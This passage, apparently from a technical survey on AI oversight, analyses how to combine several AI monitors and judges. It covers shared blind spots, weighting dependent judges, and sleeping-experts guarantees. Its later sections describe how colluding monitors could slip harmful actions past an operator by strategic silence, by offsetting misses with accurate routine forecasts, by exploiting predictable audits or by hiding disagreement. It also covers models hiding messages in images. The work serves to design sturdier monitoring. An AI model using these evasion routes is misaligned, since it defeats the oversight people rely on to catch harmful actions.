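*When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (Chen, 2026) proves that for three or more models, pairwise correlations do not determine how often all of them fail together. Chen then compared the predicted and measured rates for 67 models from 21 providers on 330 mathematics problems. All 67 failed on 5.2% of the problems, while a standard statistical model fitted to every pairwise correlation predicted 2.3%. The measured rate comes from only 17 problems, so the true rate could plausibly lie between 3.0% and 8.1%.

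A simple model explains why the prediction gets worse as the panel grows. Suppose a share *π* of cases is missed by every monitor, and on the rest each monitor fails independently with probability *a*. The share that all *m* monitors miss is *π* + (1 − *π*)*a*ᵐ. With *π* = 2% and *a* = 20%, this share is 2.8% for three monitors and 2.0% for ten. Adding more monitors of the same kind cannot reduce it below 2%.

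Monitors often read the same log or depend on the same tool, so one faulty input can lead several of them to make the same mistake. *The Illusion of Independent Quorums* (2026) simulates three reviewers who decide by majority vote. On 450 unsafe tasks, giving all three the same faulty observation raised the panel's failure rate from 0.4% to 99.6%. If the coding agent's log leaves out a command, the critic and the judge can both miss it, so at least one monitor should get its data from another source.

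The operator can measure the joint failure rate by running all the monitors on labelled harmful cases and counting the cases that all of them miss. As with a single monitor's misses, finding none among 300 cases gives an upper bound of about 1%. The format of the test also matters, because lucky guesses can hide a shared failure. On 79 science questions, Chen found none that every model missed in multiple-choice form, but ten that every model missed when the models had to write their own answers.

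No rule that picks one of the monitors' verdicts can succeed when every verdict is wrong. Adding the monitors' scores sometimes can, because several slightly raised scores may together cross a threshold that none reaches alone. This is another reason to keep the scores instead of reducing each one to a yes or no.

### What unlabelled agreement cannot detect

Methods that estimate accuracy from agreement give wrong estimates when monitors share errors. Suppose three monitors are each right 80% of the time, but the first two always give the same verdict and the third errs independently. The third then agrees with each of the others on 68% of cases. The three-monitor formula from weak supervision would put the first two monitors' accuracy at 100% and the third's at only 68%. The effect was milder in a real test on MNLI, where Kohli tried a standard method that estimates each judge's error rates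 without labels. Its accuracy was 70.7%, below the 72.0% from a simple majority vote.

*Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (Afrin and Shihab, 2026) proves that judges' scores alone cannot reveal an error that all the judges share, so more unlabelled data will not help. If every judge rates a certain kind of action two points too safe, the scores are the same as they would be if those actions really were two points safer. Disagreement measures only the part of the errors that differs between judges, so audits that target disagreement miss the shared part.

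An attacker can exploit any error that remains after averaging by trying many versions of an action and keeping the one that scores best. Afrin and Shihab's analysis puts a limit on how far that version's score overstates its quality, and this limit is proportional to the typical size of the averaged error. Nine independent judges would cut the limit to a third of a single judge's, but nine judges that share enough errors to count as only two independent ones cut it to about 70%.

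The operator therefore needs an outside check, such as an audit. Checking the judges against a stronger language model is less reliable, because any error in that model's ratings looks like an error shared by all the judges. Afrin and Shihab show how to remove this effect by using two checks whose errors are unrelated, such as a program that tests the result and a separate model.

A consistency check can find some shared errors without labels. Each monitor judges two statements of which exactly one is true, such as "this command sends data outside the project" and "this command sends no data outside the project". A monitor that accepts both has made a mistake, and if two monitors each accept both, they have made the same mistake. In an example from Gorbett and colleagues, two models accept the same false statement in ten of 100 pairs of statements. In six of those pairs they also accept the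 true statement, so the check finds six shared errors. In the other four, both models reject the true statement, so their answers are consistent and the check cannot distinguish them from correct ones.

The team tested 15 open-weight models on five datasets, reading each model's verdict either from its text or from a probe on its activations. After the team corrected for the models' tendency to answer "yes", the check found between 30% and 78% of the shared errors in text verdicts, depending on the dataset, and between 5% and 77% of those in probe verdicts. Finding no shared errors is therefore weak evidence that two monitors have no blind spot in common.

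### Giving dependent judges less weight

An operator can at least avoid counting the same evidence twice. If two monitors always flag together, halving the weight of each gives the pair the weight of one. Logistic regression can do this with enough labelled cases. Under SBayes, if an operator enters five near-identical versions of one judge alongside three other monitors, all with equal starting weights, that judge starts with five-eighths of the total. Dividing a single share among the five versions avoids this.

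Whether such adjustments improve decisions is a separate question. *A Statistical Framework for Auditing Behavioral Dependence and Induced Bias* (Kuai, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) weights each judge by its accuracy, then reduces the weight if the judge's errors overlap with those of the other judges or of the model under evaluation. It counts joint failures on easy questions more heavily, because difficulty is a poor explanation for them.

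With three judges, the full method was right 88.2% of the time, compared with 84.7% for a majority vote. Weighting by accuracy alone reached 88.1%, so the adjustment for dependence added only 0.1 points. When three judges each answer yes or no and more than half of the weight decides, every set of weights amounts to either a majority vote or following one judge. Much of the gain over a majority vote may therefore have come from following the best judge.

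Kohli's results on nine judges are no better. The methods that worked reliably closed at most 11% of the gap between the panel and nine independent judges. Weights based on the judges' error correlations closed 21% of the gap on RewardBench but did worse than a majority vote on AlphaNLI.

### Adding a different kind of evidence

Choosing models from different companies is the simplest way to seek independent errors, but it helped little in the tests by Gorbett and colleagues. With one type of probe, pairing models from different families lowered the error correlation from 0.36 to 0.26, but the share of false claims that both models accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another type, that share rose from 8.4% to 8.9%. Replacing text verdicts with probes lowered this share more, from 13.3% to 9.1%, but only because the probes were more accurate, since their errors were at least as correlated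 as those of the text verdicts.

Diversity is more useful among models of similar quality. Using models that were 74% to 87% accurate, Chen compared three different models with three answers from the single best model. The three different models scored 2.7 percentage points higher on average. When Chen tried every group of three from a pool of models of unequal quality, majority votes averaged ten points below the group's best member on hard questions.

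In *Blind to the Pivotal Vote* (Shu, 2026), seven judges decided whether 3,241 computer programs were correct. Shu then replaced one judge's vote with the result of running a fifth of each problem's tests, which is evidence that doesn't come from a language model. The effective number of votes barely changed, from 2.61 to 2.57, but accuracy improved.

| Policy | Programs on which the tests run | Accuracy |
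|---|---|---|
| Majority of seven judges | 0% | 82.4% |
| Tests replace a randomly chosen judge | 100% | 84.3% |
| Tests decide the 4–3 votes | 16.2% | 85.6% |
| Best single judge | 0% | 87.2% |
| Tests alone | 100% | 87.6% |

All of the panel's improvement came from 4–3 votes, because changing one vote cannot reverse a 5–2 majority. Running the tests only on close votes therefore loses none of that improvement under this rule. This is sensible when evidence is slow to gather, although here a test run took 49 milliseconds and a judge's verdict almost six seconds.

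This rule cannot correct mistakes that most of the judges share. Of the panel's 569 errors, 370 were on votes that were not close. The tests did better alone than as one vote in the panel because the majority could not outvote them. Likelihood ratios allow strong evidence of a different kind to override several weak verdicts, and an operator should let it.

Shu's tests could miss a bug but never reject a correct program, because they were a subset of the tests that defined correctness. The judges rejected many correct programs, so the tests were an unusually favourable source to combine with them. Few monitors for harmful actions have errors that complement each other so well.

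### Specialists that are seldom awake together

Abstention makes shared errors harder to measure. Suppose the original secrets scanner and the narrow probe are both awake on 20 actions a day, one of which is harmful. To estimate the correlation between their misses to within about 0.1, the operator needs roughly 100 harmful actions on which both gave a verdict. Random audits of 100 actions a day would take about 27 years to find them. Auditing all 20 of the shared actions each day would take about 100 days and use a fifth of the daily audits. Synthetic attacks that wake both monitors would provide enough cases sooner, but the errors the monitors share on them may differ from those they share on real attacks.

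Even when neither monitor abstains, rare flags make it hard to estimate how correlated their errors are. *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents* warns that correlation estimates become unstable when a model gives nearly the same verdict every time, as most monitors do on harmless traffic. An estimate near zero may mean only that there were too few errors to compare. Until there are enough cases that both monitors have judged, a cautious operator can count only the stronger of two flags and treat the weaker one as a reason to audit the action sooner.

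Monitors can also abstain on the same actions. Suppose the critic and the probe each abstain on 60% of harmful actions. If they abstain independently, at least one gives a verdict on 64% of those actions. If they always abstain together, for example because convoluted code causes both to abstain, that falls to 40%. The operator will miss this dependence if they calculate the correlation only from actions where both monitors gave a verdict. They can count joint abstentions in ordinary traffic without labels, but they need known harmful cases to find out whether joint abstentions are more common when an action is harmful.

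## Monitors that stay silent on purpose or act together

A monitor built from a capable model might deliberately withhold a verdict, and several monitors built from the same model might do so together. Freund and colleagues' guarantee for SBayes covers part of this problem, because it holds even when an adversary chooses which monitors are awake and what they predict.

### How much damage a coalition can do

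Suppose 999 of 1,000 monitors act together to get harmful actions past the operator, and the remaining monitor is good. If all monitors start with equal weights, SBayes's total log loss on the rounds when the good monitor is awake exceeds that monitor's by at most ln 1,000, or about 6.9, whatever the other 999 do. If the good monitor gives a harmful action a 90% chance of being harmful and the combined forecast gives it only 1%, that action alone adds ln(0.9/0.01), or about 4.5, to the excess.

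In the table, the coalition gives every harmful action a 0.9% chance of being harmful, and the operator learns the outcome each time.

| Harmful action | Good monitor's weight beforehand | Combined forecast | Excess loss | Total excess |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.1% | 1% | 4.5 | 4.5 |
| Second | 9% | 8.9% | 2.3 | 6.8 |
| Third | 91% | 82% | 0.1 | 6.9 |

If the pipeline blocks actions above 50%, two harmful actions get through before the good monitor dominates. Adding colluding monitors helps the coalition little, since even a million would raise the limit only to 13.8. If the 999 colluding monitors are versions of one model and the operator splits a single starting share among them, the limit falls to ln 2, about 0.7, and the first forecast cannot be below 45%.

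The limit applies to the *net* excess, however, so a coalition can offset its misses by forecasting well on routine actions. Suppose the good monitor gives every harmless action a 1% chance of harm and the coalition gives it 0.01%. Each harmless action then lowers the coalition's excess by about 0.01, so 450 of them offset another miss that adds 4.5. The coding agent takes 9,980 harmless actions a day, enough for the coalition to miss all 20 harmful ones every day without breaking the guarantee. If the good monitor gave harmless actions a 0.1% chance of harm instead, the coalition could offset only about two misses a day.

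The operator can close most of this loophole by adding a copy of each monitor that is awake only when the monitor gives more than a 50% chance of harm. Routine actions then don't count towards the regret against that copy. The copies bring the number of entries to 2,000, so the regret limit on the rounds when a copy is awake is ln 2,000, or 7.6. The coalition can regain room under that limit only when the good monitor raises a false alarm, and it takes about two false alarms at 90% to offset one miss.

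These figures depend on log loss and SBayes. *Malicious Experts versus the multiplicative weights algorithm in online prediction* (Bayraktar, 2020) studies a forecaster with one honest expert and one malicious one. The malicious expert can impose extra losses on the classical multiplicative-weights algorithm, but an adaptive version resists the malicious expert better.

### Deliberate silence and missing audits

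None of these limits apply on rounds when the good monitor is silent. On those rounds, the coalition can get any number of harmful actions through, although it cannot reduce the good monitor's weight, because SBayes leaves a silent monitor's weight unchanged.

A colluding monitor also risks less by staying silent than by falsely calling an action harmless. The false verdict lowers its weight if an audit reveals the harm, but silence never does. A monitor that is the only one competent to judge some kind of action could therefore stay silent about harm of that kind indefinitely and keep its weight.

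A probe that stays silent on purpose would have trouble hiding the pattern from an operator who audits silent cases. Suppose a probe normally gives a verdict on 1,000 actions a day, six of them harmful, and starts staying silent on three of the six. If it is also silent on 1% of the harmless actions, its silence has a likelihood ratio of 50, nearly as high as that of a flag from the broader scanner in the earlier example. The probe would have to stay silent on half of the harmless actions too to make its silence uninformative. Its coverage would then drop by half, which the operator can see without auditing any cases.

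If people audit a random 1% of actions, a coalition would get about 200 harmful actions through on average before the good monitor dominated, instead of two. If the coalition can tell which actions people will audit, it can forecast honestly on only those, and the guarantee is worthless. The operator should therefore draw the random audits after the monitors have given their verdicts.

### Hiding a monitor from the pool

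Several teams or companies may supply the monitors, and each supplier can choose which ones to offer. Blum and Lykouris treat each group of inputs as a player that wants low loss on its own members. If sleeping regret is low, the combined signal does nearly as well for a group as its own best monitor, so the group has no lasting reason to leave the system. Blum and Lykouris call the system *incentive-compatible* if a group also has nothing lasting to gain by hiding a monitor. Standard sleeping-experts algorithms do not meet this condition.

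The proof uses the earlier example in which adding a general judge, with a loss of 0.2 on every action, raised AdaNormalHedge's average loss from about 0.1 to at least 0.15. If the judge belongs to a team responsible for all the actions, that team does better by withholding it.

The probe's weight depends on *R*, its total lead over the algorithm so far. On the specialist's half of the actions, the probe has a loss of 1 and the algorithm's loss soon settles near 0.2, so *R* falls by about 0.8 per action. On the other half, the probe has no loss and the algorithm's loss is at most 0.2, so *R* rises by at most 0.2 per action. *R* therefore falls overall, which drives the probe's weight to zero.

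The judge's *R* falls more slowly, so the algorithm follows the judge at least half the time on the actions the probe would get right. That adds at least 0.1 to the loss on those actions, or 0.05 to the overall average. If the team hides the judge, the probe's weight is still zero, but the algorithm follows the probe because no other monitor is awake.

Blum and Lykouris fix this by running a separate multiplicative-weights algorithm for every combination of groups. Within each combination, the algorithm's loss stays close to that of the best monitor. Hiding a monitor either leaves the best one in place or removes it, so it cannot lower the loss for long. In the example, the separate algorithms learn to follow the probe on the first half and a monitor with a loss of 0.2 on the second half. Their average loss is 0.1 whether or not the team offers the judge.

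This has the same drawback as the separate learners described earlier, since 20 groups can form about a million combinations. Blum and Lykouris left open whether an efficient algorithm could give both guarantees. In this example, withholding the judge happens to help the operator too, but the quality of the signal then depends on how well each team can predict the algorithm's behaviour.

### Monitors that misreport to gain weight

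A supplier that earns money or influence from its monitor's weight may tune the monitor to increase that weight rather than to report its best estimate. *Online Prediction with Selfish Experts* (Roughgarden and Schrijvers, 2017) models this by giving each expert a private belief *b* and letting it report a different probability *p*. The paper gives the example of weather forecasters who report a 5% chance of rain as 25% because people dislike being surprised by rain.

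Whether honesty pays depends on the loss function. If an expert's weight falls in proportion to the absolute error, its expected loss is:

*b*(1 − *p*) + (1 − *b*)*p* = *b* + *p*(1 − 2*b*)

For any belief below 50%, this is smallest at *p* = 0, so an expert that believes 49% reports 0. If a second expert is certain of the event and reports 1, an equally weighted vote is tied, although the average belief is about 75%. This would be a serious problem when harm is rare, because a monitor would report 0 for both a 1% chance and a 40% chance, and the operator could not rank the actions for audit.

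With squared error, the expected loss is smallest at *p* = *b*, so an expert does best by reporting its true belief. Loss functions with this property are called *proper*. For absolute loss, Roughgarden and Schrijvers prove that no natural algorithm can bring regret per round to zero when experts are selfish. Their best truthful randomized algorithm has an expected loss of at most 2.62 times the best expert's in the long run.

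Log loss is also proper, but SBayes can still reward bluffing. Suppose the combined forecast is 1% and a monitor with very little weight believes the chance of harm is 3%. An honest report of 3% raises its expected weight by only about 4%. A report of 100% maximises its expected weight, tripling it. A harmful outcome would then multiply its weight by 100, but the monitor believes there is a 97% chance of a harmless outcome, which would reduce its weight to zero.

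A low-weight monitor that maximises the expected *logarithm* of its weight does best by reporting its estimate honestly. It also expects to gain by speaking whenever its estimate differs from the combined forecast, so if it trusts its estimate, wanting more weight gives it no reason to stay silent.

*No-Regret and Incentive-Compatible Online Learning* (Freeman, Pennock and colleagues, 2020) shows that even squared error fails to make honest reporting the best strategy when experts care about their share of the total weight. In the paper's example, one expert believes an event has a 50% chance and all the others report 0%. If the event happens, the others lose weight, so whatever weight the first expert keeps is a larger share of the total. It therefore gains by reporting more than 50%, which lets it keep more weight in that outcome. With many experts, its best report is about 67% if the update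 halves the weight of a completely wrong expert, and about 53% if the update removes at most a tenth of an expert's weight.

Their remedy, Weighted-Score Update, works directly with shares:

new share = old share × (1 − *η* × (own loss − weighted average loss))

An expert's expected new share now falls linearly with its own loss, so its best strategy is to minimise its expected loss. With a proper loss, that means reporting honestly. Over *T* rounds with *K* experts, regret is at most 2√(*T* ln *K*). On forecasts from a public prediction contest, the regret was almost identical to that of ordinary multiplicative weights. With squared error, though, an algorithm that ignores incentives can keep regret to the order of ln *K*, so the proven bound for the truthful method is substantially weaker.

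This guarantee covers an expert that cares only about its share in the next round. *No-Regret Incentive-Compatible Online Learning under Exact Truthfulness with Non-Myopic Experts* (Komiyama, Mehta and Mortazavi, 2025) extends truthfulness to experts that care about any future round. Before each new round, its method goes through all past rounds. For each one, it picks an expert at random and gives it a penalty point with probability ½ plus a quarter of its loss in that round. It then follows the expert with the fewest points. For *N* experts over *T* rounds, regret is of order √(*TN*), apart from a logarithmic factor. With 1,000 monitors, √(*TN*) is about 12 times √(*T* ln *N*).

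Both guarantees concern experts acting alone, and a coalition can gain weight under Weighted-Score Update by hiding its disagreements. Suppose two monitors with equal weight put the probability of harm at 20% and 60%. If they report honestly, their average squared error is 0.40 if the action is harmful and 0.20 if it is harmless. If both report 40%, the averages fall to 0.36 and 0.16, so their combined share of the weight is higher in either case. The operator no longer sees the disagreement that would have marked the action as worth auditing. Neither model lets experts abstain, so neither guarantee covers strategic silence.

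### Sharing audit results with dishonest partners

Operators who use the same monitors could learn faster by pooling their audit results, but some operators might post false ones. *Collaborative Prediction with Expert Advice* (Christiano, 2016) gives an algorithm for this problem, where the experts may be unreliable, as usual, and the users may also lie about their losses.

A direct solution would use a separate specialist for each combination of an expert and a possible set of honest users, which is far too many. Christiano instead has each expert learn which users to advise. An expert advises a user when, based on its record with that user, doing so is likely to raise its weight. Otherwise it stays silent and its weight doesn't change. Staying silent for this reason is useful here because it keeps each expert with the users it serves well.

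Suppose 100 operators share 1,000 monitors, each operator sees 10,000 outcomes, and one monitor suits all the honest operators. Leaving out constants, an honest operator working alone has a regret of about 263. If half the operators are honest and each knows whom to trust, perfect pooling lowers this to 37. Without that knowledge, Christiano's algorithm lowers it to about 107. With only ten honest operators, the algorithm's regret is about 173, so pooling helps even when 90% of the participants lie. An honest operator must still see its own losses correctly, so the algorithm cannot help if the operator's auditors also miss the harm.

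### Requiring agreement instead of outcomes

Some harms leave nothing for an auditor to find. A model can hide a message in an image so well that no inspection of the image would reveal it. Kalai, Kalai and Zamir (2025), in *Consensus Sampling for Safer Generative AI*, address such cases by combining the models that *generate* outputs. Their method assumes that at least *s* of *k* models are safe, without knowing which, and repeats two steps up to *R* times:

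1. Pick a model at random and have it produce an output.
2. Calculate the probability that each model would have produced that output. Accept the output with a probability equal to the average of the *s* smallest values divided by the average of all *k*.

The algorithm abstains if it accepts nothing in *R* attempts. With three models, two of them safe, it always accepts an output that all three would produce with the same probability. If one model would produce an output 90% of the time and the other two only 0.1% of the time, it accepts that output about once in 300 tries.

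The probability of an unsafe output is at most *R* times the average risk of the *s* safest models. In each attempt, the chance of returning a given output is the average of the *s* smallest probabilities the models assign to it, which cannot exceed the average over the *s* safest models. Adding up *R* attempts gives the bound. How often the method abstains depends on how much the safe models overlap. The overlap of two models is the sum, over all outputs, of the smaller of their two probabilities. If two safe models out of three have an overlap of 0.2, the method abstains with probability at most 0.9^*R*, or 12% for *R* = 20.

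In a test with 30 image prompts, one of three sources hid a fictitious card number in every image. Choosing a source at random would return such an image a third of the time. Consensus sampling returned none, and its abstention rate fell from 37% with one attempt to zero with four. The hidden-message source was easy to catch because it gave its own images a probability of one. Having no failures in 30 prompts is also consistent with a true failure rate of up to 12%. Long texts are harder, since even safe models rarely give the same long answer similar probabilities. *Towards Provably Secure Generative AI* (2025) builds on the method and adds a way to identify models that are unsafe on particular tasks.

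Consensus sampling does not combine monitors' verdicts, but an operator could apply it to "allow" and "block" because, as Kalai and colleagues note, overlap is the same as agreement for yes-or-no decisions. Suppose two sound monitors would each allow a certain harmful action 1% of the time, and a third, colluding monitor would always allow it. Following a monitor chosen at random would allow the action 34% of the time. Consensus sampling with *s* = 2 would allow the action at most 2% of the time, however many attempts the method makes.

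If two of the three collude, the operator needs *s* = 1. With a single attempt, the method then allows the action 1% of the time and otherwise abstains, which triggers the fallback. SBayes can cope with 999 bad monitors out of 1,000, but it needs outcomes. Consensus sampling does not, but it is of little use unless most monitors are sound. An operator who cannot audit some kind of harm therefore has more reason to pay for monitors from independent developers.

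### Model judges that favour familiar text

Judges may favour their own model's outputs, a bias called *self-preference* that could look like collusion. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues (2026) had eight recent models answer 620 questions from doctors, then rank all eight answers to each question with authorship hidden. On average, a judge placed its own answer 1.22 positions higher than the other judges placed the same answer. The effect ranged from 0.32 positions for Qwen 3.8 27B to 2.94 for GPT-5.6 Sol. On simulated conversations with patients, it averaged between 0.53 and 0.62 positions.

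Showing the judges who wrote each answer reduced the effect slightly, by 0.09 positions, which is hard to explain if the judges were deliberately helping their own model. Familiarity with the writing is a more likely cause. *Who Judges Matters* (Awuni, Achenie and colleagues, 2026) found that judges from four open-weight families gave their own family 3.4 to 8.4 percentage points more support than other judges did, although no judge evaluated its own outputs. The judges found text from their own family about twice as predictable per word. Accounting for predictability reduced the estimated family effect by 61%, though this does not prove that predictability caused it.

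Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, removed writing style as a factor by having ten models judge sets of story constraints selected from a shared list. Self-preference disappeared when the judges were not told who had made each selection. When selections were labelled, judges raised their scores for those labelled as their own and lowered them for those labelled as another model's, whether or not the labels were true. An operator can prevent this part of the bias by removing the agent's name from what a judge reads.

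The bias is common but not universal. *PRIMEAPE* (2026) compared judges with human labels and with unrelated judges, and found self-preference in most pairs of related models. In *Generating Constructive Feedback on Stories via Reinforcement Learning* (2026), however, a large Qwen judge was 2.78 percentage points harsher on its own family than the other judges were.

Scores and rankings can also show opposite biases. GPT-5.6 Terra scored its own medical answers 0.75 points lower on a five-point scale than the other judges did, yet ranked them 2.22 positions higher. For a monitor with an alert threshold, the relevant bias is in its scores, which the operator should measure by comparing several judges on the same actions.

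A colluding monitor would have to recognise a harmful action, hide it, and coordinate its verdicts or silences with other monitors or with the agent. The judges in these studies were far from doing this, since they mostly compared ordinary answers, could not communicate, and had nothing to gain from the result. A judge's preference for one acceptable answer over another is weak evidence about whether it would clear an action it had recognised as harmful.
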